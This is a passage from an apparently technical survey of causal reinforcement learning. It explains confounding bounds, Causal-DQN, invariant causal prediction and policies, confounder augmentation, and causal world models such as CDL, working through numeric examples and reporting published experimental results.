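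E[R | s, do(a)] = p · E[Rₐ | s, A = a] + (1 − p) · E[Rₐ | s, A ≠ a]

The first average is in the file, since the demonstrator really did take action a in those cases. The second is unknown, because those cases received a different action, but it has to lie between 0 and 1. Therefore

p · E[R | s, a] ≤ E[R | s, do(a)] ≤ p · E[R | s, a] + (1 − p)

In the clinic, 270 of the 500 treated patients recovered. If the clinic had treated the other 500 too, anywhere from none to all of them might have recovered, so treating all 1,000 would have produced between 270 and 770 recoveries.

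| Policy | Recorded rate | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.7 |
| Treat no one | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.5 |

The ranges overlap, so we cannot tell from the file which policy is better. They would overlap with any numbers. If an action was taken in a share p of the cases, its lower bound is at most p, and the upper bound for any other action is at least p. Bounds of this kind can therefore never prove that one action beats another in the same state. More records do not narrow the ranges, because each action's range has width 1 − p, where p is that action's share.

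An agent that must choose anyway can pick the action with the highest lower bound, which is called worst-case learning. In the clinic, this leads to the wrong choice. The agent treats no one, because the lower bound on the recovery rate is 0.33 without treatment and 0.27 with it. The actual recovery rate without treatment is 0.5, so the agent's regret is 0.2, the same as if it had taken the records at face value.

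Caution works better when the misleading action is rare. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) describes a player of the video game Pong who hits the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. To a learner who cannot see the opponent, centre shots look better than they are. Suppose that, in positions that look alike to the learner, the player aims for the centre 10% of the time and always wins the point, and otherwise aims for a corner and wins 70% of the time. The centre has the higher raw win rate, at 1 against 0.7, but its lower bound is only 0.1, against 0.63 for the corner, so a learner that compares lower bounds would choose the corner.

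The lower bound is the share of all cases in which the demonstrator took that action and received the reward. Worst-case learning therefore tends to favour whatever a successful demonstrator usually did. This is sensible if the demonstrator is an expert, but the clinic's doctors were treating far too few people.

### A deep Q-network that assumes the worst

Li and colleagues extend the one-step bound, which they credit to Charles Manski, to problems with many steps. Writing L(s, a) for the lower bound on the best achievable return, their equation is

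L(s, a) = P(a | s) · (E[R | s, a] + γ · E[max L(s′, a′) | s, a]) + (1 − P(a | s)) · (r_min + γ · min max L(s″, a′))

Here r_min is the lowest possible reward, each maximum runs over the next action a′, and the minimum runs over all states s″. Whenever the demonstrator did something other than a, we assume that a would have earned the lowest reward and led to the worst state. With one step and rewards between 0 and 1, the formula reduces to the clinic's lower bound.

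Their algorithm, Causal-DQN, builds this into a deep Q-network. For each record, it updates the estimate for the recorded action towards the usual target, as an ordinary network would, but it also updates the estimates for all the other actions towards the worst-case target. In the clinic, the targets for "treat" would be the real outcomes of the 500 treated patients and a zero for each of the 500 untreated ones, which average 0.27. The network does not need to estimate P(a | s) separately, because the proportion of records with each action already weights the two targets. It finds the worst state by sampling states and taking the one with the lowest estimated value.

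The tests used twelve Atari games, with a strong game-playing agent as the demonstrator. The researchers used maps of which parts of the screen influenced its play, then hid some of those parts from the learners. In Pong they hid the opponent's side and the score, in Boxing the right half of the ring, and in ChopperCommand the radar. They chose what to hide so that a good strategy was still possible.

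The experiment compared Causal-DQN with two deep Q-networks that learned from the demonstrator's play, one of which had a memory, and with a third agent that learned by playing the masked games itself. Each learner trained for a million steps, and the scores are averages over five random seeds. The last row rescales each game's scores so that random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1.

| Game | Demonstrator | DQN playing for itself | DQN on demonstrator's play | Causal-DQN |
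|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131.2 |
| Gopher | 5,480.6 | 288.8 | 752.0 | 7,327.2 |
| Mean of all twelve, rescaled | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

The network with a memory averaged 0.09. Causal-DQN beat the other three methods in every game, and in seven games it also beat the demonstrator, which could see the whole screen.

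Confounding probably explains only part of this huge gap. The network that played for itself had no confounded data and still averaged just 0.13. Li and colleagues say that it begins to learn after about three million steps, so one million was too few. The networks that learned from the demonstrator's play had another handicap, because a Q-network easily overrates actions that the demonstrator hardly ever took. Lowering its estimates for those actions would help even without a hidden cause. The comparison included no method designed to correct this without causal reasoning, and no network that simply copied the demonstrator.

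Causal-DQN also received new play from the demonstrator throughout training, rather than learning only from a fixed dataset. The detailed version of the algorithm sometimes replaces the demonstrator's move with a random one, so some of the experience consisted of interventions. The theory also assumes that the hidden causes are drawn independently at every step, whereas a hidden opponent in Pong stays near its previous position.

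With a second, stronger demonstrator, Causal-DQN's rescaled mean was 0.55, against almost zero for the rival methods, but it lost to some of them in Asterix and Boxing. In Boxing, the new demonstrator fought in the right half of the ring, which the learner could not see, so its play contained nothing useful for the visible half. When the researchers hid the left half instead, Causal-DQN reached the maximum score of 100. Worst-case learning still needs a demonstrator who acted well in situations the learner can recognise.

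Li and colleagues report no tests on games without confounding, but the formula shows that the agent can reject the better action in such games. The bound still holds, but the agent is guarding against confounding that isn't there. Suppose the clinic had picked 10% of its patients at random and treated them. The recorded rates would then be the correct 0.7 and 0.5, and any ordinary method would choose treatment. The lower bounds would be 0.07 for treatment and 0.45 for no treatment, so the cautious agent would treat no one.

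*Causal Flow Q-Learning for Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2026) reports a harder comparison, against six established methods for learning from fixed data. In its 25 simulated robot tasks, the expert had acted on exact positions but the learner saw only blurry, partly blocked images. The causal method's average success rate was about 1.2 times that of Flow Q-Learning, the method it was built on. On moving a single cube, it succeeded 81% of the time, against 82% for the best rival. The tasks differ from the Atari games, but the average gain of about a fifth is probably a better guide than the tenfold gap in Atari to what worst-case learning adds to a competent method.

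This version also replaces the minimum over all states, which proved too pessimistic, with the lowest estimate from several trained networks. Fewer networks generally worked better. The practical method departs from the theorem because disagreement between networks mostly reflects a shortage of data, while uncertainty due to a hidden cause remains however much data there is.

### Using records to speed up later trials

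An agent that may eventually act can combine the records with its own trials, but it should not count the two as the same kind of evidence. Suppose an agent counts the clinic's thousand records as its own results and always picks the option with the higher estimated recovery rate. It begins by treating no one, because the records give a recovery rate of 0.66 without treatment and 0.54 with it. Its new patients recover at a rate of 0.5, so the estimate for no treatment slowly falls, but it takes 1,500 untreated patients to reach 0.54. About 300 more of those patients would have recovered if treated.

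Bounds are safer to carry over from the records. If the agent's trials show that one action is worth more than another action's upper bound, it can stop trying the other. Suppose the doctors had given drug B to 90% of patients, with a recorded recovery rate of 0.3. B's upper bound is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.37, so once trials show that drug A's recovery rate is clearly higher, the agent never needs to test B. In the original clinic, this would save no trials, because the upper bound for no treatment is 0.83 and treatment achieves only 0.7.

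Bareinboim and colleagues extend this kind of transfer from one-step problems to sequences of decisions. In *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim use upper bounds on the value of each state to design extra rewards that guide the agent's exploration. An upper bound can overestimate a state's value but not underestimate it, so the agent is less likely to neglect a good state.

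The robot experiments also included a phase of online practice, after which the causal method was about 8% ahead of Flow Q-Learning on average. The researchers had to change its objective for this phase because data the robot collects itself are not confounded. In two groups of tasks, it was best to drop the worst-case assumption entirely when practice began. In another, the agent did better by learning from old and new data in equal parts, with the worst-case objective for the old data and the ordinary objective for the new. It could do this only because each record was labelled with its source.

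### When the agent's own intention is evidence

Trials can hide something that records reveal. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), imagine a casino with two slot machines that can sense whether a gambler is drunk. Which machine a gambler is drawn to depends on drunkenness and on whether the machines' lights are blinking, but the gamblers do not know this. The casino sets the chance of winning as follows, and all four situations are equally common:

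| Situation | Gambler's natural choice | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, no blinking | Machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober, blinking | Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk, no blinking | Machine 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk, blinking | Machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Gamblers who follow their instincts win 15% of the time on either of two machines. When an inspector assigns people to the machines at random, both pay out 30% of the time, the legal minimum. Neither the records nor the experiment gives any reason to prefer one machine, but gamblers would win 45% of the time if they always played the machine they were not about to choose.

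With the experiment's results, the agent can use the equation behind the worst-case bounds to calculate the win rate missing from the records. Half of the gamblers intend to play machine 1 and win 15% of the time on it, while the experiment gives a 30% win rate for all gamblers. If q is the rate at which the other half would win on machine 1, then 0.3 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q, so q = 0.45. The agent should then choose the action a with the highest E[Rₐ | intended action]. This quantity is counterfactual because it concerns an action other than the one the gambler was going to take. With more than two actions, this calculation is not enough, but the agent can stop before each move, note what it was about to do, and then experiment separately for each intention.

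The researchers tested the idea with Thompson sampling, a standard method in which the agent draws a plausible payout for each machine from its current beliefs and plays the machine with the highest draw. Over 1,000 plays, the standard version had an average regret of 150, the same as choosing at random, which adds 0.15 per play. A version that treated the intention as an ordinary observed input had a regret of 11, and the full method, which also used the records, had a regret of 0.9. In a second casino, where one machine looked better in the records and the other looked better in the experiment, the regrets were 84, 13 and 5, respectively.

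Most of the improvement thus came from letting the agent see its own intention, which an ordinary algorithm can do. The records helped less because they cover only half of what the agent needs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that they can provide starting estimates of the results of following an intention, but the agent has to learn the results of going against one by trial.

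Schulte and Poupart doubt that this matters much for artificial agents. People may not know why they are drawn to a machine, but a program's learning algorithm normally has access to all the inputs behind its choices, so the intention adds no information. The method seems more useful when a person forms the intention and a program makes the final choice. A program at the clinic could ask what the doctor was about to prescribe and learn something about severity from the answer.

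### Matching an expert who saw more

An imitator may never see the rewards, which makes its task harder in one respect. It can still match an expert who had more information, as long as the extra information does not create a hidden link between the expert's action and the reward.

For a single decision, there is a graphical test closely related to the back-door criterion. We first delete the arrows that leave the action, so that any remaining connection between action and reward comes from shared causes. We then look for a set Z of variables that the imitator can observe before acting and that blocks all the remaining paths between action and reward. If such a set exists, the imitator can copy the expert's action frequencies P(a | z) and expect the same average reward. This works because, among cases with the same z, the expert's choice was unrelated to anything else that affected the reward,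 so a random draw with the same frequencies does equally well.

If the clinic's doctors judge severity only from a blood test, an imitator that also sees the result meets the condition, even though severity itself is hidden. It also meets the condition if the doctors' hidden reasons have nothing to do with recovery, such as a preference for prescribing on Mondays. It fails the condition if the doctors judge severity by looking at the patient and the imitator can't see the patient.

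When a causal graph fails the test, imitation may still work, but it is not guaranteed to. An imitator that knows only that the doctors treat half of their patients can toss a coin to decide whether to treat each one. With the original drug, this gives a recovery rate of 0.6, the same as the doctors achieve, because the drug helps everyone equally. A different drug might raise the recovery rate of severe cases from 0.3 to 0.5 but lower that of mild cases from 0.7 to 0.5. With the same habits as before, the doctors would then achieve 0.58, while the imitator would achieve only 0.5. The causal graph is the same for both drugs, so the imitator could not have told from the graph alone which situation it was in.

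Bareinboim and colleagues give a complete graphical condition for when behavioural cloning can match the expert. They also show that an imitator with partial knowledge of the reward can sometimes outperform the expert.

In tasks with many steps, an imitator can use the history to infer what it cannot see. Shao considers experts who observe some of the variables hidden from the imitator, while other variables are hidden from both. If a ticket seller knows about a coming festival, for instance, recent prices may reveal it to an imitator. But the history also contains the effects of random events that nobody observed, and an imitator can mistake these for reasons to act, a form of the causal confusion that affects driving networks. Shao's algorithm uses earlier history as an instrument to separate the expert's reasons from these effects, and it outperformed existing methods on simulated ticket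 pricing and robot control.

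## Does relying on relationships that hold in every training environment help in a new one?

According to the invariance argument, an agent should rely on relationships that stay the same when circumstances change. Records from several hospitals can show which relationships these are, but more records from a single hospital cannot. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) explains that if X causes Y and no hidden cause affects both, a shift in X leaves P(Y | X) unchanged. A variable that is only correlated with Y, such as the colour of the clinic's waiting room, can stop predicting Y when something else changes.

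In 2016 the statistician Jonas Peters and colleagues introduced invariant causal prediction, a method that infers causes by searching for sets of variables that predict an outcome in the same way in every environment. Under certain conditions, these variables are the outcome's direct causes. The method doesn't require a causal graph, but each record must be labelled with the environment it came from.

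### The price of stability

Suppose an agent chooses drug doses. Y is the dose a patient needs, and the agent loses the square of the difference between Y and the dose it gives. It sees the patient's body weight X, on a suitable scale, and the reading Z of a meter that estimates the required dose:

Y = X + N₁

Z = Y + N₂

The two noise terms are independent and average zero. N₁ has variance 1 and N₂ has variance v. Body weight is a cause of the required dose, and the meter reading is an effect of it. If the agent gives the dose (1 − w)X + wZ, its error is wN₂ − (1 − w)N₁, so its expected loss is

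(1 − w)² + w²v

This is smallest at w = 1/(1 + v). In the training hospital v is 0.1, so the best rule is (0.1X + Z)/1.1. Its loss at any other v is (0.01 + v)/1.21. The table compares it with two other rules, in the training hospital and in one with worn-out meters:

| Dose given | Loss at v = 0.1 | Loss at v = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1X + Z)/1.1 | 0.09 | 8.27 |
| X | 1 | 1 |
| (10X + Z)/11 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

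Ignoring the meter is worse by 0.91 in the training hospital and better by 7.27 in the other one. It is better overall if more than one patient in nine will be treated with a worn-out meter. If meters get only slightly worse, the first rule remains better until v reaches 1.2.

The third rule, the best for v = 10, beats using X alone in both hospitals. Ignoring the meter gives the best worst-case result only if there is no limit to how bad the meters can get.

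An agent could discover that the meter is unreliable by comparing two training hospitals, one with v = 0.1 and one with v = 0.5. The best coefficient on the meter reading is 0.91 in the first and 0.67 in the second, so the relationship that uses both variables differs between them. With body weight alone, the best prediction is X and the error variance is 1 in both hospitals.

### Keeping the causes of reward

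*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to problems with many steps, where the agent has to predict a whole sequence of rewards. It covers families of environments that share the same underlying states, dynamics and rewards but look different to the agent, for example because the lighting in a room changes or somebody moves a robot's camera.

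Their theorem requires that each observation reveal the underlying state, that the observed variables influence one another only from one step to the next, and that each environment differ by an intervention on a single observed variable. The agent can then safely keep only the direct and indirect causes of the reward. The indirect causes matter because they affect later rewards. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but the agent also needs their velocities to predict where they will be next.

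Causal prediction is related to *bisimulation*, an older way of grouping states that behave alike. Two states belong in the same group if every action has the same expected reward in both and the same probability of leading to any given group. For example, a dishwashing robot could group all views of a kitchen that differ only in the wallpaper. Zhang and colleagues prove that keeping the direct and indirect causes of the reward produces a bisimulation grouping that works in every environment in the family.

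To find these variables, their first algorithm applies invariant causal prediction to the reward, then to each cause it finds. It handles only linear relationships, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. For images, they use a neural network trained to predict rewards and next observations and to keep a second network from identifying which environment the data came from.

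The experiments were small. In a linear problem with three variables and three training environments, the first algorithm dropped the irrelevant variable and made no extra error when that variable changed. The neural version was trained on images of a simulated running cheetah against two background colours. It predicted movement against new colours better than a model trained on the pooled data. With new camera angles, its errors in imitating an expert still grew, but more slowly than those of the alternatives.

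They also tested an agent that had to swing up a pole. They gave it misleading copies of the state, multiplied by 1 or 2 in training and by 3 in the test. They also added noise to the true state so that the copies looked more reliable. The method left a smaller gap between training and test performance than pooling the data did. In most of these tests, the new environments differed from the training ones in the same respect as the training ones differed from each other, which is the most favourable case.

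### Invariant policies

Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Policy Learning*, studied how to learn one-step decisions from recorded data. They showed that if the agent observes every relevant variable, ordinary learning from the pooled data already gives the best worst-case performance, so invariance can help only when some relevant variables are unobserved.

The theorem does not apply to the waiting-room example, where the agent observed severity and still learned to go by the room. The theorem assumes that every combination of observations can occur in every environment, but in training no severe patient ever sat in the other room. Invariance is relevant in the dosing problem because the required dose is hidden.

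In the researchers' example, action 0 adds a hidden variable U to the reward and action 1 subtracts it. The agent sees a variable X₁ = γU + noise, where γ depends on the environment. In training γ is 1, so the agent learns to choose action 0 when X₁ is positive. If U and the noise are both standard normal, this policy gains an average of 0.56 per decision. In a new environment where γ is −1, it loses an average of 0.56, while a policy that ignores X₁ neither gains nor loses from U on average.

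An *invariant policy* chooses actions using only a set of observed variables given which the reward has the same distribution in every environment. An agent can find one from recorded data only if at least one such set exists and the relationships that are stable in the training environments are also stable in the new ones. Under these conditions, the best invariant policy does at least as well in every environment as always taking the same action.

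Further assumptions are needed for the stronger guarantee that no other policy has a better worst case. Every hidden variable must affect the reward directly. For each environment, there must also be another where the observed variables have the same distribution but the unstable ones carry no information about the hidden causes. The second assumption corresponds to meters that can become arbitrarily bad.

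Stability is also harder to test in decision problems. If the doctors in the records based their actions on X₁, a shift in X₁ changes those actions and therefore the rewards, so a stable set of variables can look unstable. To correct for this, Saengkyongam and colleagues resample the records to imitate a policy that uses only the variables under test.

The researchers tested the method on data from about 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies from person to person. They sorted the 21 research groups that had supplied the data into four environments, trained on three and tested on the fourth. The invariant method did about as well as ordinary methods. They then removed two genetic variables and added an artificial predictor whose relationship to those variables changed between environments. The invariant method now did better than the others in most tests,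 although in one of the four environments it failed to exclude the artificial predictor. The method therefore showed a benefit only after the researchers had added the problem it is meant to solve.

### Training against altered confounders

Another approach keeps all the variables but breaks the correlations between them during training. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that in training always meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night, because of patterns of human activity it cannot observe. The car may drive badly if a special event causes heavy traffic at night.

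In Ding and colleagues' model, a hidden cause affects several parts of the state but not the reward directly. The agent looks for the policy that does best under the worst distribution of the hidden cause within some distance of the training distribution. Ordinary robust reinforcement learning guards against changes in the transition probabilities without regard to what causes them. Ding and colleagues prove that there are problems with T steps, and rewards between 0 and 1, where an ordinary robust policy scores at least T/8 less than theirs in the worst case. They do not establish how common such problems are with this theorem.

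The algorithm cannot change the hidden cause, so it imitates the effect of doing so. It replaces the value of one variable in a stored state with the value from another state that differs greatly in that variable but little in the others. For instance, it might give a night scene daytime traffic. A learned model containing a causal graph then predicts what happens next, and the agent trains on a mixture of real and altered data.

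The researchers tested it on eight simulated driving and robot-arm tasks. The averages below are scaled so that soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard algorithm theirs is based on, scores 1 when nothing changes.

| Method | Unchanged environments | Shifted environments |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| SAC with random noise added to states | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| SAC with worst-case noise added to states | 0.94 | 0.39 |
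| Bisimulation-based features | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Altered confounders | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The new method was best on every shifted task. The bisimulation method did worse than plain SAC on six of the eight, but it scored only 0.49 without a shift, so it had already partly failed to learn the tasks.

These figures come from tasks that the method's designers created, with the kind of shift it was meant to handle. When they added strong random noise to one of the robot tasks instead, the method scored 0.44 and plain SAC scored 0.46. The states were short lists of numbers, not images. Swapping values can also break real causal relationships, and when the researchers altered more than 80% of the data, performance fell in both the original and the shifted environments. Designers who control a simulator can also vary its settings directly, without guessing which values to swap.

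### Agents in 2026

Misleading cues still affect agents. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model that could search the web or run code. During training, a tag resembling a web-index label appeared on all the factual questions and none of the mathematical ones. When the researchers put the tag on school mathematics problems, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Penalising each tool call that another model judged unnecessary removed the effect. This remedy did not require comparing environments, because the judging model supplied the missing information about when a search is useful.

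*DSAP*, a method Wang, Zhao and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference, is designed for agents that are given a goal and must cope with new ones. A hidden property, such as an object's shape, may affect both the current state and the goal. The agent learns a causal graph of how its actions change the state, and uses the graph to filter the state and choose actions. Wang and colleagues report that DSAP generalises significantly better than existing methods. They prove that the graph is identifiable if the agent observes all the state variables and the data contain no accidental independences. But the graph is only a proxy for the hidden property, so adjusting for it may leave some bias, as adjusting for the nurse's notes did in the clinic.

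*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) describes a method that ignores distractors in images by discarding anything that does not influence a particular reward. The agent must relearn its representation when the reward changes, because the new reward may depend on information that was discarded. One of the paper's main theorems holds only if the representation keeps all the relevant information exactly, which the paper's encoder cannot do.

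### Where stable relationships mislead

The most basic failure occurs when the training environments are too few or too similar. If both training hospitals had meters with v = 0.1, the rule that relies mainly on the meter would look perfectly stable. Zhang and colleagues found that their image method could not separate causes from distractions with a single training environment. In Saengkyongam and colleagues' simulations, spreading the same number of records over more environments made unstable variables easier to detect.

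A shift can also change the causal mechanism itself. Suppose a new version of the drug requires Y = 2X + N₁, while the meters still have v = 0.1. If X averages zero and has variance 1, the rule that uses body weight alone now has a loss of 2. The rule that relies on the meter has a loss of 0.10, because the meter still tracks the required dose when its relationship to body weight changes. An effect of the dose, such as the meter reading, can therefore predict it more reliably after a shift than a cause, such as body weight.

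In da Costa Cunha and colleagues' example, the self-driving car that ignores the colour of the sky relies on road curvature, speed and steering. On an icy road, the same steering angle turns the car less because the tyres have less grip, which is not one of those variables, even though the laws of physics are unchanged.

If the agent cannot observe the causes, there may be no stable relationship to find. If a hospital recorded the meter reading but not body weight, for example, the agent could use only an unstable predictor or none. Even when the causes are in the data, a test may not find them. Saengkyongam and colleagues' search for causes of the reward in the warfarin data returned an empty set, which can happen when the variables are strongly correlated.

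Finally, a correlate may stay reliable wherever the agent is used. If every hospital maintains its meters well, an agent that ignores them loses accuracy for no benefit. Developers cannot tell from the training data whether a correlate will stay reliable, because that depends on what changes later.

### Choosing which relationship to hold fixed

Invariant causal prediction assumes that the distribution of the outcome given its predictors stays the same across environments, but sometimes a different relationship is the stable one. Suppose a symptom occurs in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. In a town where 10% are ill, a person with the symptom has a 47% chance of having the disease. In a town where half are ill, the chance is 89%. A method that requires a stable P(disease | symptom) would discard the symptom, even though it is informative in both towns and P(symptom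 | disease) is the same in both.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, let the data decide among three relationships. With φ as the features that a network extracts from its input, the candidates are:

- P(φ | Y), which suits cases where the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms.
- P(Y | φ), which suits cases where the features cause the outcome.
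- P(φ), which suits some cases where a hidden cause affects both the outcome and the features.

For each candidate condition k, the method calculates a score V_k for how strongly the relationship depends on the environment. It then trains the network to predict well while keeping a weighted average of the scores low. Each weight is proportional to exp(−βV_k), so the condition with the lowest score counts most. The method raises β during training, so all three conditions have influence at first and one gradually dominates. The objective has to include good prediction because features that never varied would satisfy the first and third conditions but would be useless.

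Given 5,000 artificial examples generated from one of the three structures, the method picked the right structure at least 95% of the time. On five harder problems built from published causal graphs, it was right in 75% to 95% of runs. It also needs varied data. In one test, its accuracy was 71.5% with two training environments, 89% with three and 96.5% with four.

Better identification did not always lead to good predictions. In one experiment, the network had to tell low handwritten digits from high ones. Colour matched the correct answer 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% in the test. Ordinary training scored 27.2%, and invariant risk minimisation, which holds P(Y | φ) fixed, scored 21.3%. Behnam and Wang's method scored highest at 45.2%, but this was still below the 50% expected from guessing, so the network was evidently still using colour.

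On three standard collections of photographs and drawings, their method beat ordinary training by 2.1 to 4.4 percentage points when they froze the main image network. When they trained the whole network, the advantage disappeared on one of the test splits (95.0% against 95.1%). They set the strength of the invariance penalty using accuracy in the test environment, which a designer would not know before deployment. In one of the image collections, none of the three relationships held exactly.

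All these experiments involve prediction from fixed data, so they do not show that the method would help an agent that acts. An agent's policy affects its data, and two environments can look different simply because the agent behaved differently in them. A method that chooses between relationships would have to distinguish these differences from changes in the environment, as Saengkyongam and colleagues do by resampling.

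## How does a causal world model predict what happens after the environment changes?

Invariant methods ignore relationships that change between environments. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) argue in *AdaRL* that the more environments an agent trains in, the less those environments may have in common, and that the parts that change can also be informative. *AdaRL* therefore keeps those parts and models how they change.

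A *world model* is a learned predictor of what follows from an agent's actions. The agent can use it to compare plans before acting. A *causal world model* also predicts correctly after interventions on the environment, such as somebody moving an obstacle or replacing a door's motor.

An agent that acts for itself can usually learn the effects of its own actions. Kori and Russo (2026) note in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* that it must have tried those actions in the relevant states. But the agent may never have moved an obstacle or replaced a motor, so a model that fits all its data can still be wrong about what happens after someone makes such a change.

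### One mechanism per variable

Suppose ten on/off variables, such as whether a particular door is open, describe a building in which a robot has two actions. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and therefore 2,048 combinations of state and action. For each combination, an unrestricted transition table specifies the probability of every next state. These 1,024 probabilities sum to 1, so the last one follows from the other 1,023, and the table has 2,048 × 1,023 = 2,095,104 parameters.

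A causal model splits the table into one mechanism per variable:

P(s′ | s, a) = Πⱼ P(s′ⱼ | parents of s′ⱼ, a)

The *parents* are the current variables with an arrow to the variable being predicted. If each variable has two parents and also depends on the action, its mechanism covers 2³ = 8 cases and needs one probability for each. The whole model then has 80 parameters. If somebody replaces the motor of one door, the agent has to relearn that door's 8 parameters and can keep the other 72.

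These numbers assume that the variables' next values are independent of one another, given the current state and the action. This assumption alone would reduce the count to 10 × 2,048 = 20,480, but it fails if a gust of wind can slam two doors at once. The rest of the saving comes from each variable having few parents and from knowing which they are. To relearn only 8 parameters, the agent must also know which mechanism changed and encounter all eight cases again. The numbers also apply only to tables. A neural network does not store a separate number for every case, so splitting it up may save much less.

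### Learning the graph from experience

An agent usually has to learn the parents from data. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot in a room with two doors and a clock. An ordinary "dense" model predicts the next position of door A from everything in the room, so its prediction may be wrong when the clock shows a time that did not occur in training.

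Their algorithm, causal dynamics learning (CDL), tests each possible arrow separately. To decide whether variable i is a parent of variable j, it measures how much i improves the prediction of j when the model already has the action and all the other current variables:

CMIᵢⱼ = E[log P(s′ⱼ | s, a) − log P(s′ⱼ | s without sᵢ, a)]

This quantity is the conditional mutual information, and CDL draws the arrow if it exceeds a small threshold. Suppose an obstacle can block door A, and the model gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.9 with the obstacle's position and 0.6 without it. The score is then log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. Removing the clock leaves the probability at 0.9, so the clock scores zero.

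Wang and colleagues prove that one such test per pair is enough under certain assumptions. The agent must observe the full state, every variable must affect its own next value, and no variable may affect another within the same time step. The next values must be independent of one another given the current state and action, and the data must contain no accidental independences. Because causes come before effects, the direction of each arrow is known. However, the test could reject redundant variables that are both causes. For example, if the state includes both a robot arm's joint angles and its hand position, each makes the other look unnecessary.

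Training a separate predictor for every pair of variables would take too much computation, so CDL uses one network for each variable it predicts. The network turns each input into a list of features, then combines the lists by taking the largest value at each position. To remove an input, CDL sets its features to minus infinity, so they are never the largest. This mask lets the same network predict from all the inputs, from all but one, or from the parents alone. Training improves all three predictions together, and the input left out of the second is picked at random each time. In the harder environment, the agent also earns rewards for finding situations where the full prediction is more accurate than the parents-only one, because this suggests that the graph is wrong.

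CDL then uses the graph to shorten the state. It keeps every variable that the agent's actions can affect, directly or indirectly, and every variable that influences one of these. In the example, it keeps the doors and the obstacle and drops the clock. The agent can use this shorter state for many tasks, but not for one that depends on the clock, such as a task that rewards opening door A at one o'clock. The shorter state may still include more than a task needs. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that many tasks need the agent to control only one or a few of the variables that CDL keeps.

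For each new task, the agent learns to predict the reward from the shortened state and plans with the cross-entropy method. In a task about changing the colours of objects, it samples 64 sequences of three actions and uses the model to predict the total reward of each. It keeps the best 32, samples new sequences that resemble them, and repeats this for five rounds before it acts.

Wang and colleagues tested CDL with a simulated robot arm at a table that held a movable cube, a fixed cube, a cube that moved at random, and three drifting markers that could not touch anything. After training, they put the markers in unfamiliar positions and measured how well each model predicted everything else. CDL remained about as accurate as before, while the dense models became much less accurate, with drops of 60% to 90% in some of the complex environments. Agents using CDL also needed the least experience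 to learn to lift and stack the cube, and performed best in unfamiliar states.

In these tests, the right response to the change was to ignore it, because the markers had no effect on anything else. The tests do not show that CDL would predict correctly if a cube became heavier, which would change a mechanism.

The learned graph for the robot arm was also incomplete. CDL classified 90.2% of the possible arrows correctly but found only 61.2% of the true ones. These figures imply that roughly 135 of the 552 possible arrows were real, so a graph with no arrows would have classified about 75% of them correctly. The researchers had also picked the threshold that gave the closest match to the true graph, which would be unknown in practice. Many of the missing arrows concerned rare events, such as the fixed cube blocking the arm. Leaving them out has little effect on average accuracy but would matter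 if somebody moved the fixed cube into the arm's path.

CDL had no advantage in a grid world where objects push and block one another. Every object there could affect every other, so the correct graph contained all the arrows and the causal model was itself dense.

### Arrows that depend on the situation

A cube's movement usually depends on a robot's hand only while the hand is holding it. A single causal graph for all situations must always include an arrow from the hand to the cube, whereas a *local* causal graph includes it only when the two interact, so it can be much sparser.

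A model that chooses a causal graph for each situation can choose the wrong one when it meets an unfamiliar value. Wang and colleagues compared CDL with Neural Production Systems, which picks one parent for each variable according to the current state. In a task where objects' colours affect one another, CDL was 97.3% accurate in both familiar and unfamiliar states, while the accuracy of Neural Production Systems fell from 88.0% in familiar states to 35.7% in unfamiliar ones. However, some objects in this task had several parents, so the one-parent limit also reduced the accuracy of Neural Production Systems.

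In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) questioned whether ordinary robot benchmarks have sparse graphs. They took eight simulated tasks, including balancing a pole, running and swimming, and used the simulator to calculate how a tiny change in each current variable would alter each variable at the next time step. If the graph has no arrow from one variable to another, the derivative for that pair must be zero in every state.

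In four of the eight tasks, no pair of state variables had a derivative that was always zero, while in the other four, between 5.25% and 18.75% of pairs had one. In all eight tasks, the action variables affected every state variable at least some of the time. These percentages are upper limits because the researchers could check only the states their trained agents visited.

Many derivatives were zero part of the time, often depending on whether there was contact. When a robot finger pushed an object, more variables affected one another than when the object spun freely. This supports using local graphs rather than a single sparse graph.

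The result is less damaging to methods like CDL than it may seem. Pandaram and colleagues counted any influence above 10⁻¹² as an arrow, and a model that ignores very weak influences may still predict well. Most of their tasks also involve a single jointed body, where forces pass from one part to the next. The causal graph for a dozen separate objects on a table may well be sparser.

### Recombining recorded transitions

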